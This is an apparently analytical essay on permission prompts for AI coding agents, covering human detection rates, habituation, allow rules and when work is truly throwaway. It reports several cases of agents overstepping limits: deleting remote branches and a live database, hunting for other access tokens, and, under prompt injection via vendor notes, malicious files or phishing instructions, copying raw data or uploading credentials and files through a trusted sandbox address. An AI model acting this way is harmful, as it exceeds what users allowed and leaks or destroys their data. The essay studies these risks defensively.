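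The rules also saved little time. Participants with standing rules answered seven fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, but setting up the rules took about half a minute. The remaining difference of 13 seconds could be due to chance. Over a longer period, the setup time would matter less. Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, well below the twenty seconds assumed for c earlier.

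The 59.6% figure may differ from d because Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, while d concerns actions that the user would refuse after reading and understanding them. Most people who approved the call to the airport probably didn't mind it. Without that call, participants who decided on every action blocked about 68% of overreach. But approval doesn't always mean that the user wanted the action. Before the simulated day began, participants had said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the participant had put in that category, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered in the particular case or read too quickly. If all 24 approvals were mistakes, d was 57% for these prompts.

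### Why one study found 60% and the other 14%

The two studies differ in too many ways to say for certain what explains the gap. Session length, the easiest difference to check, accounts for little of it. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous actions even early in a session.

The wording of the prompts probably matters more. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" states the consequence, whereas a shell command leaves the reader to work it out, as the deletion in case B does. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the information in a prompt can change the result. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. In one scenario, the user allows the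 agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can see the problem only if the prompt shows where the file's contents came from.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
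|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Better information raised the hit rate by about 31 points from the first format to the last, though the gain in the last step, from the plain log to the rearranged facts, could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless requests rose too, by about six points. In case B, with p at 1 in 100, moving from the first format to the last would save another $62 on average. It would take 17 more seconds of the manager's time, worth about 42 cents, and lead to a few more needless refusals. None of this helps if the dialog is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues note that the action a user approves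 can differ from the one that runs.

The decisions also differed. Yan's participants had to decide whether to buy a lounge pass or let an assistant read their messages, and people usually know whether they want such things. Anthropic's testers had to judge what a technical command would do to an unfamiliar project.

Their roles also differed. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if they were supervising a new assistant, so responding to the prompts was their task. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Most developers are in the testers' position, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure for everyday coding despite the experiment's weaknesses.

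Finally, overreach was common in Yan's study, where seven of the 18 actions (39%) went beyond the task. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, each met a single planted command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. Psychologists have studied the effect of such differences in frequency for two decades, mostly with pictures.

### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

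Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for knives. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. The half who couldn't change an answer missed 10% of the tools when one in two displays contained a tool, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. The other half could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same rates. Participants had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. Later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays found that a chance to correct didn't remove the effect.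 The result is still a concern for permission prompts, because the command usually starts as soon as the user presses yes.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, but missed 30% of the same cancers in ordinary clinical work, where few cases do. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as radiologists' normal error rate, because the set included many difficult cases, but the comparison still holds because the cancers were the same.

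The closest match to a permission prompt is an e-mail experiment in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). People handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock point out that if software filters out most attacks, people become worse at catching those that remain. Similarly, a more reliable agent lowers p but may also lower d, so a user could miss a larger share of the few harmful actions left.

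People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they need more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, a standard framework for analysing yes/no judgements, performance depends on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and on a threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised the threshold substantially but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

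In Yan's first group, participants refused 59.6% of overreach and about 6% of necessary actions. Suppose the same people became more reluctant to refuse. By a rough calculation with the standard model, they would catch about 47% of overreach if they refused 3% of harmless actions, which is close to the most that Claude Code's approval rate allows, and about 30% if they refused 1%. The same calculation for Hossain and colleagues' short description gives 27% and 14%. The last number is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, but that is partly luck, since the model uses simple assumptions about how people judge and Anthropic's testers saw different commands. A higher threshold for refusing could still explain a large part of the gap between the studies, even if nobody became worse at recognising danger.

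Caruso and colleagues found larger effects in small studies, a pattern that often appears when journals publish striking results more readily, so the true effect may be smaller. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Users of an agent seldom get feedback that quickly, so the effect at permission prompts may be weaker. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for coloured letters and asked them at intervals whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, they attributed most of the extra misses when letters were rare to mind wandering. If this explanation is right, a user might fail to consider the command at all.

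Yan's results also don't clearly support an effect of frequency. Among participants with the automated reviewer, 70% of prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% for those who decided on every action. If only frequency mattered, the first group should have caught more overreach, but it caught slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are high compared with the low-frequency condition in most of the visual experiments, where targets appeared in 2 to 5% of trials.

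Users also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of danger if it is rare, even when other kinds are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a search game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a developer who reliably notices file deletions might still miss a command that publishes an access token if she has never seen one before.

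Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in extra trials with known targets and told people afterwards how they had done. People missed fewer rare targets, but mainly of the kinds that the extra trials contained. A company could do something similar by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, and telling the user afterwards. The planted prompts would take some of users' time, but they would also measure d among people working on their own code.

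The uncertainty about d doesn't change the answer in case A or case B, but it matters for the shared test server. There, a hit rate of 60% instead of 13.6% would lower the break-even probability from one in 82 to one in 360.

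## How repeated prompts lose their effect

The formula includes h because the hit rate d can change with the number of prompts a user has already answered. To estimate or reduce h, we need to know why people approve carelessly. Habituation, tiredness and a reasonable decision not to read the prompts would look the same in an approval log, but they need different remedies.

### Why people stop reading

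Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal as it is repeated without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it as a form of learning. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model and responds less if the two match, without the user deciding to stop reading. Users can therefore overlook a dangerous prompt if it looks like the harmless ones they saw before.

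Tiredness comes from the effort of making decisions, so it should build up with every decision, whatever the prompts look like, and affect everything else the user does in that hour.

The third explanation is that ignoring most warnings makes sense. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are being rational rather than lazy, because the effort of following it costs them far more than the attacks it offers to prevent. The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. If reading one costs $0.50 and the possible loss is $20, reading is worthwhile only when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 40, even for a user who never misjudges a command. A developer who has approved two hundred test runs without trouble has good reason to believe that the chance is lower than that.

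| Explanation | What should restore attention | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A prompt that looks different, or time away from prompts | Fewer prompts, with a changing appearance |
| Tiredness | Rest | Fewer decisions, with the important ones early |
| Reasonable neglect | Evidence that the danger is real | Removing prompts that are nearly always false alarms |

Neglecting prompts is reasonable only if the user can tell which ones are safe to ignore. The analyst in case A loses nothing by approving her queries unread. If she later does the work of case B, the prompt will look much the same, but approving it unread, which made sense for the clone, could cost $20,000.

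### Brain scans and a test on phones

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments on habituation. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings among them were. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another twenty appeared in four versions: with a symbol, with a red background, jiggling, or growing in size. The remaining images showed ordinary software, some of them new each day.

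Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings were repeated, but less for warnings that changed. People's eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The new images helped to rule out tiredness as the cause, since it would have dulled the response to them as well. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanner study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

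In the second experiment, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on this list. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of those included a forbidden permission.

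At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76%. These rates come close to directly measuring d over time, because the students knew in advance which requests to refuse. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline, since they saw only five warnings a day.

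Reasonable neglect is harder to rule out. No student suffered harm from a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. But both groups had the same harmless experience, so the 21-point difference between them must come mainly from the design. At the end of the experiment, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones, so they apparently still believed in the danger. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could still have any of the three causes.

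Users reviewing an agent's prompts have to notice new text in a familiar box. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% recognized the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who recognized a change to a third. Claude Code's prompts have the same weakness, because the box stays the same and the danger is in one line of text.

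### Warnings that people heed

People don't always click through, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million real security warnings in May and June 2013. The table gives the share that users clicked through to reach the website anyway. Malware warnings appear for sites that could infect the computer, phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings when the browser cannot verify a site's identity.

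| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users on their own computers, trying to reach sites they wanted to visit, heeded between 77% and 93% of the malware and phishing warnings. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore every security message. Anthropic's testers refused a far smaller share of dangerous commands, 13.6%.

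The warnings that people heeded were almost always right, because the list of dangerous sites behind them had a negligible rate of false alarms. SSL warnings often result from a badly configured server, and users clicked through many more of those. A prompt before a harmless command, such as a test run, is more like an SSL warning, and most agent prompts are probably of this kind.

Browser warnings were also rare. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged 2.8 in about five weeks, and those that showed any SSL warnings averaged 3.7. An agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes.

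Browser warnings also gave users a different choice. A warning filled the page and urged the user to leave, and she could often find what she wanted on another site. Claude Code's prompt reads "Do you want to proceed?" and doesn't recommend an answer, and refusing delays work the user has just asked for.

Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL warning more often and faster than a less common one. That warning, for a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. About half of the clicks through the most common warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

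Akhawe and Felt interpret this pattern as warning fatigue. It could also mean that users had good reason to ignore the most common error, if that error was the one most often harmless. Akhawe and Felt doubt this because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, where 80% to 88% of users confirmed an exception for each common type. But Firefox recorded the type only after a user had begun to add an exception, and by then many cautious users had left.

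Other data suggest that users do apply some judgement. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that whether people heeded Chrome's malware warnings depended on their browsing history. Familiarity with a site can be a sensible reason to doubt a warning, although attackers can take over a trusted site.

Technical skill doesn't seem to guarantee that people heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident about their computers. They didn't measure skill directly, but the finding is a reason not to assume that developers read warnings more carefully than other people.

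### Fewer prompts in Windows

Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control, which made Windows Vista ask for confirmation when a program tried to change the system. OSnews' *Rethinking User Account Control* reports that in Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions, with a session ending at logoff or after 24 hours. These prompts came from 775,312 different programs. By August 2008, 168,149 programs caused prompts, and prompts appeared in 33% of sessions.

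The number of programs that triggered prompts fell by 78%, but the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only about a third. A few widely used programs probably caused most of the remaining prompts. With agents, a few routine commands may likewise cause a large share of the prompts.

In Windows 7, Microsoft stopped prompting people by default when they changed Windows settings themselves, but still prompted them when a program tried to make changes. Users could also turn the prompts off altogether. Computerworld reports that a senior executive had cited a study of "click fatigue" as a reason for reducing the prompts. On 75% of machines, the only account had full administrator rights, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that such users could approve a change just by clicking yes. The published figures show that a company can remove many prompts while keeping others, but not whether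 people read the remaining ones more carefully.

### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports developers' own accounts, drawn from interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
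|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviews contain signs of all three explanations. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, which could be habituation or a sensible conclusion from experience. Another found it exhausting to read each request and approve it by hand. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Time spent reading matters more to someone in a hurry, so by Herley's reasoning this person has more reason to skip it.

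The high share of users who check writes and deletions more carefully supports reasonable neglect, because they seem to focus their attention where L is large. But they can do this only if they notice that a request is a write or deletion. Someone who skims for words like "delete" will miss a deletion inside a script such as `dedupe.py`.

The survey probably overstates how careful developers are. Its participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to respond. They also reported their own behaviour, which nobody checked against logs. When asked about attention in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

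### How users get rid of prompts

Users who are tired of reading prompts can also stop them from appearing by writing allow rules. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one for an interpreter, such as `python:*` or `node:*`. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule for `python:*` approves every command that starts with `python`, including the script that deletes customers in case B. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

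The wording is unclear about whether 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed the agent to run any code; in the second, about 24% of active users had done so. Either way, many users may never see a prompt before a dangerous command. Anthropic adds that the share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

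62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at some point. That figure includes very different decisions. A rule for `npm test` is a good use of "don't ask again" in a project with harmless tests, but a rule for `python:*` usually allows much more than the user had in mind.

Frequent prompts seem to push people to grant broader permissions. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, said prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic says permission fatigue was driving engineers at Gusto to bypass checks entirely before the company adopted auto mode. However, 22.4% of survey respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or code off-limits.

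*Let the Agent Do It?* warns product designers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. A harness that learned from a user's clicks which actions to approve could permanently allow actions the user had accepted carelessly in one afternoon.

### What one more prompt costs

We can estimate h with an example. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in a session, and any of them could trigger a prompt. Three of the actions touch real data, and one of those three is harmful, with L = $20,000. Based on the early and late hit rates of Anthropic's testers, we set d to 0.17 if the user sees only three prompts and 0.05 if she sees all 60.

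| | Prompt for all 60 | Prompt for the three on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate d | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Expected saving (d·L) | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Time at $0.50 per prompt | $30 | $1.50 |
| Net value | $970 | $3,398.50 |

The 57 extra prompts cost $28.50 in time and $2,400 in lost protection. The lost protection per prompt, h, is therefore about $42, which is 84 times the $0.50 cost of answering one. A prompt that costs little to answer can still be expensive overall if it comes before one that matters.

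This calculation assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline in d, which Anthropic's comparison of different testers can't establish. The example also places the harmful action late in the session. If the action were equally likely to come at any point, and d fell steadily from 17% to 5%, d would average 11%. Prompting for everything would then save $2,200, and h would be about $21.

The phone experiment gives some support for the assumption because it followed the same people over time. Vance and colleagues estimated that each additional warning reduced the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 2.7%. If we start from a d of 0.17 and apply this reduction 57 times, d falls to about 0.04. The close match with Anthropic's 5% is partly luck, since the students saw their warnings over three weeks and the testers saw theirs in one session.

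Asking less often also carries a risk, because the harness may fail to identify which actions touch real data and so leave the harmful action out of the three that trigger a prompt. With the figures in the table, asking about only three is still better if those three include the harmful action at least 29% of the time, so even a crude way of choosing them is good enough. But if d were 0.136 regardless of the number of prompts, they would have to include it about 99% of the time. The case for fewer prompts therefore depends heavily on whether repetition lowers attention.

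The estimate leaves out users who turn prompts off. If the 57 extra prompts raise the chance that the user switches to bypass mode by ten percentage points, the three useful prompts lose a tenth of their value, or $340. Some of the effect of 60 prompts in a day may also last until the next day. In the phone experiment, a break of a day or more raised the odds of rejection only about as much as 29 warnings had lowered them, though this estimate is imprecise.

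### Remedies and how long they last

Changing the appearance of warnings greatly slowed the decline in their effect over the three weeks that Vance and colleagues tested it, but didn't stop it. They used 16 designs, half of them animated, in sets of four, and switched sets every four days. All the students who received changing warnings noticed the changes. The changing designs didn't improve recovery between days.

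Each student in the phone experiment saw only about 70 warnings over three weeks. If the statistical model is extended beyond that point, the rejection rate with changing warnings would fall to 55% after roughly 180 warnings. A user who answers 60 agent prompts a day would reach that number in three days. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that new colors and animations can't make up for a very high number of prompts.

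Moving the buttons is a simpler way to interrupt an automatic click. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which people in risky situations ignored a security warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions. The experiment took place in a laboratory session, so over weeks of use people might still learn to find the right button without reading the text.

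Requiring extra clicks looks less promising. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users clicked through more often. Of the users who opened the last dialog in Firefox's SSL warning, 85% confirmed the exception. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary to carry it out. They didn't design the study to test the effect of extra clicks, and the warnings differed in other ways, so a more demanding step might still work. For example, a harness could ask the manager in case B to type the number of rows she expects to lose. She can't do this by reflex, and she would probably have to look at the data first.

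A step like that would be unbearable sixty times a day, but it might be acceptable for three prompts a day on real data. Those prompts could also have a design that never appears on routine requests. Attention would probably still decline, but more slowly, because a user would take almost five working weeks to see as many prompts as the students saw in three weeks.

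## What counts as throwaway work

Reserving prompts for real data works only if someone can tell real data from data that doesn't matter. Work is throwaway if the worst outcome costs less to fix than one prompt costs to answer. With the figures used so far, that means less than $0.50, or about twenty seconds of the user's time.

### The argument against prompting

The claim that prompts on throwaway work are pure overhead rests on five premises:

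- The user can recreate everything within the agent's reach for less than a prompt costs.
- Nothing the agent can read is confidential.
- No credential, network path or shared resource leads from the setting to anything that matters.
- Nobody will rely on the result without checking it.
- The user knows all this.

If the premises about recreation, confidentiality, outside access and reliance hold, L is smaller than c, so a prompt isn't worth showing at any values of p and d. The same was true of the ten-cent clone in case A. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show that one of the premises is false.

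The user's knowledge doesn't change what can go wrong, so a prompt in a harmless setting is useless whether or not she knows the setting is harmless. Her knowledge matters when deciding whether to turn the prompts off, because a user who only assumes the setting is harmless risks a loss she hasn't checked for.

The premise about reliance is easy to overlook because no data is damaged when the premise is false. The query in case A counts readings where the temperature is empty. If the dataset records a missing temperature as −9999, as some weather archives do, the query finds no gaps, and a report based on it will be wrong. A prompt would help the analyst notice this only if she already knows how the dataset marks missing values. Reviewing the results is a better check, since a station with no gaps in forty years should make her suspicious. Work that somebody will rely on isn't throwaway,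 but it may need a review at the end rather than a prompt before each query.

### Read-only, public and disposable

People often justify skipping prompts by calling the data read-only, public or disposable. Each word supports only one or two of the premises:

| | Cheap to recreate | Nothing confidential | No outside access | Somebody checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes, since nothing changes | No | No | No |
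| Public | Usually, by downloading it again | Yes | No | No |
| Disposable | Yes | No | No | No |

Even the "yes" entries apply only to the thing the word describes. A read-only database login doesn't stop the agent from deleting files through the shell, and a public dataset may sit in a folder with private notes. Even if a database is read-only, public and disposable, the agent that queries it may hold a password to something else.

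The label "public" also describes who may read something, without identifying who wrote it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* describes a vulnerability that let a code repository's settings file run a program when Claude Code started, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Someone who downloaded a public repository just to look around could have run a stranger's program. Anthropic fixed this by reading such settings only after the user's decision.

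### Case A, with and without a forgotten password

Case A meets the premises, assuming the clone runs on the analyst's own machine and she reviews the results. Her queries are throwaway work, and she should turn off the prompts for them. This conclusion doesn't cover other commands in the session, such as one that uploads a file, because the agent's shell can reach the rest of her laptop.

The conclusion would hardly change if recreating the clone took twenty minutes of her time, or $30. The work would no longer be throwaway by the strict definition, but at d = 0.136 a prompt would be worthwhile only if more than one query in eight would ruin the clone. Read-only queries would ruin it far less often than that.

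The setting would no longer be throwaway if it also contained a forgotten `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords, with the login for a live customer database. An agent could use that login to reach data that matters. Agents do find such files. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that went looking for other access tokens after a login error.

Prompts before the weather queries still wouldn't protect anything. Claude Code lets the agent read project files without asking, and the text of a query doesn't show whether the agent has seen the password. Only a prompt before the command that uses the password could help. Moving the password file to where the agent can't read it takes less time than answering two prompts, and makes the queries throwaway again.

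A new copy of a project can contain passwords that were copied into it automatically. Git, the most widely used version control program, lets one repository have several working folders, called worktrees. According to Anthropic, a new worktree normally doesn't include untracked files such as `.env`, which can contain passwords. But if the project has a `.worktreeinclude` file, Claude Code copies the ignored files listed there into every worktree it creates with Git, including those for subagents, which are agents that take on part of a larger job. A developer who set this up months earlier may have forgotten that each new worktree contains her passwords.

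A permission prompt also does little to protect a password when the request appears to come from the user. InfoQ describes an Anthropic test in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An employee who had just pasted in that instruction would probably have approved a permission prompt too.

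### Reads that cost somebody money

BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, hosts large public datasets that anyone can query without changing them. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a standard rate of $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) of data processed, after a free tebibyte each month. The person who runs the query pays, not the owner of the data. After the free allowance is used up, a query that processes more than about 82 gibibytes costs more than a fifty-cent prompt.

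The bill can be far higher than that. In *Warning*, the forum user Tim reports a $14,000 bill for running a script on HTTP Archive, a public record of how websites are built. A maintainer of the dataset estimated that the script had processed about 2.5 petabytes. BigQuery's web page estimates the size of a query before it runs, but Tim used a Python library that shows an estimate only if the programmer requests a dry run. Tim ran the script himself, but an agent that wrote and ran the same script would incur the same bill.

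Such queries are not throwaway, even if they look harmless. An ordinary permission prompt would probably not have helped Tim, because the text of a query doesn't show its price. Adding `LIMIT 10` limits the result to ten rows, but Google still charges for all the data in the columns the query selects. Cancelling a query partway through may not reduce the charge either.

Tim wished that the service had cut him off at $5,000 or less until he confirmed that he wanted to continue. A permission prompt triggered by the running total, rather than by each query, would have taken him a few seconds and could have saved $9,000. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* recommends a stricter limit, a daily quota after which users can't run further queries. A quota of one tebibyte a day caps the daily cost at $6.25. The software developer Simon Willison likewise advises setting a tight budget limit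 on any credential that can spend money. A user who never enters a credit card stays in BigQuery's free tier and can't be billed for any query.

Reading can also burden the people who run the server. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots, which account for 35% of page views, and describes constant disruption for the teams that maintain the infrastructure. Those bots crawl entire sites. An agent that looks up forty articles adds almost no load, so that work is throwaway. Fetching 200,000 pages in a loop is not, although the user may never notice the load. She can usually avoid the problem by downloading the data once, if the owner offers a download, and letting the agent query her copy.

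### A disposable copy of customer data

Suppose the manager in case B lets the agent practise on a copy of the customer database. She can restore the copy for a few cents, so a bad deletion doesn't matter. But the work isn't throwaway, because the copy holds every customer's name, address and order history, and nobody can undo a leak.

Harnesses mostly let an agent read freely and make it ask before it changes something. On this copy, the danger comes from reads, and changes are harmless, so prompting before each deletion would interrupt the user for no benefit. The actions that deserve attention are those that send data somewhere.

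Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads go to the model provider whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. The shop may not have a contract that allows this. A sandbox with any network access can also leak whatever the agent can read, even if it allows only trusted addresses. InfoQ describes an incident in which a malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of trusted destinations.

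Before the agent starts, the manager can make the work safer to treat as throwaway by deleting the columns the task doesn't need and replacing names and e-mail addresses with codes. The agent can still find the duplicates if identical addresses get the same code. Order histories can identify people even without names, so she should delete them too unless the task requires them.

### Copies that stay connected to the original

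A Git clone is a separate copy of a repository, so deleting it leaves the original untouched. But according to Git's manual, cloning also saves the source's address as a remote named `origin`, which later commands use to fetch changes. `git push` can send changes back to the source if the user's credentials permit. Those credentials are usually stored elsewhere on the machine, so a new clone has the same access as the old one.

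When an agent works in a clone and has the right to push, its edits and tests are throwaway work, but its pushes are not. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The user could keep permission prompts only for commands that change the remote repository, or remove the agent's right to push.

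File edits in a Git worktree are throwaway, but Git commands that change branches or settings are not. Git's manual describes a "throwaway" worktree for experiments, which doesn't belong to any branch. It has its own files but shares nearly everything else with the main copy, including branches and, by default, configuration. If an agent deletes a branch from inside the worktree, the branch disappears from the original repository too.

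The type of copy therefore makes a difference:

| Type of copy | What it shares with the original on disk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree | History, branches and, by default, configuration | Git commands in the copy can change the original |
| Ordinary clone of a local folder | Stored history, through hard links (two names for one file) | Little in normal use, but damage to a shared file affects both |
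| Clone made with `--shared` | Stored history, which exists only in the original | Deleting branches in the original can corrupt the clone |
| Clone made with `--no-hardlinks` | Nothing | Only pushes reach the original |

A clone made with `--shared` can't damage the original repository, but changes to the original can damage the clone. That is fine for an hour's experiment but risky for a week's work. Git's documentation suggests `--no-hardlinks` for backups.

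According to Anthropic's documentation, when an agent works in a worktree, Claude Code blocks its file editor from changing the main copy and blocks shell commands that run there or point Git at it. But these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so the agent could still use `cp` to overwrite a file in the main folder. The user has to rely on her ordinary permission and sandbox settings to prevent that.

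Permission rules can also outlast the worktree. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command there, Claude Code usually saves the rule in the main copy's settings. The rule then applies to the main copy and every other worktree, even after the user deletes the original one. So the analyst's broad rule for `psql` could still allow the deletion in case B, even if she had made the rule in a worktree she later deleted.

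### Three hours in a scratch folder

A setting can also stop being throwaway while the user works in it. At nine o'clock, a developer gives the agent an empty scratch folder. By noon, it holds the only copy of three hours of her notes and half-finished code. At $90 an hour, L has risen from zero to $270. A deletion prompt is now worth its cost if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 73, at d = 0.136. By the strict definition, the folder stopped being throwaway as soon as it held more than twenty seconds of work that she would have to repeat.

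A scratch folder can come to hold work the user wants to keep, even though its name and the agent's permissions stay the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several practitioners described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. An agent that tidies up leftover files at the end of a task could delete a morning's work from the scratch folder.

Automated reviewers may not catch such a mistake either. Anthropic explained in March that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review those edits through version control. But if the agent overwrites an untracked file, Git has no earlier version to compare or restore.

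Tools for deleting worktrees handle this better. Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains untracked or modified files unless somebody forces it. If an unnamed worktree is clean when an interactive session ends, Claude Code removes it without asking. If the worktree holds changes or new commits, Claude Code asks whether to keep or remove it. These checks depend on what the user could lose, rather than on the type of command. They don't apply when an agent deletes the files through the shell.

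The developer can make the folder nearly throwaway again by saving her work somewhere the agent can't reach. In a worktree, even a commit helps, because Git stores it in the main repository, where it survives if the agent deletes the folder. In a standalone scratch folder, Git stores the commit inside the folder, so an agent that deleted everything there would delete the commit too.

### A live resource that looks like a test copy

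An agent may also wrongly assume that a shared resource is a test copy, which Anthropic gives as an example of an honest mistake. In April 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's explanation that the error should have stayed within the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from there. That year, AI companies also disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let their models reach real organisations.

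A resource like this is not throwaway, even if the agent believes it is. The label "staging" reflects how people intended the system to be used, but the agent can delete anything its credential allows. The agent's description of a resource therefore can't establish that it is throwaway, and the user's impression isn't much better if it comes from the same label.

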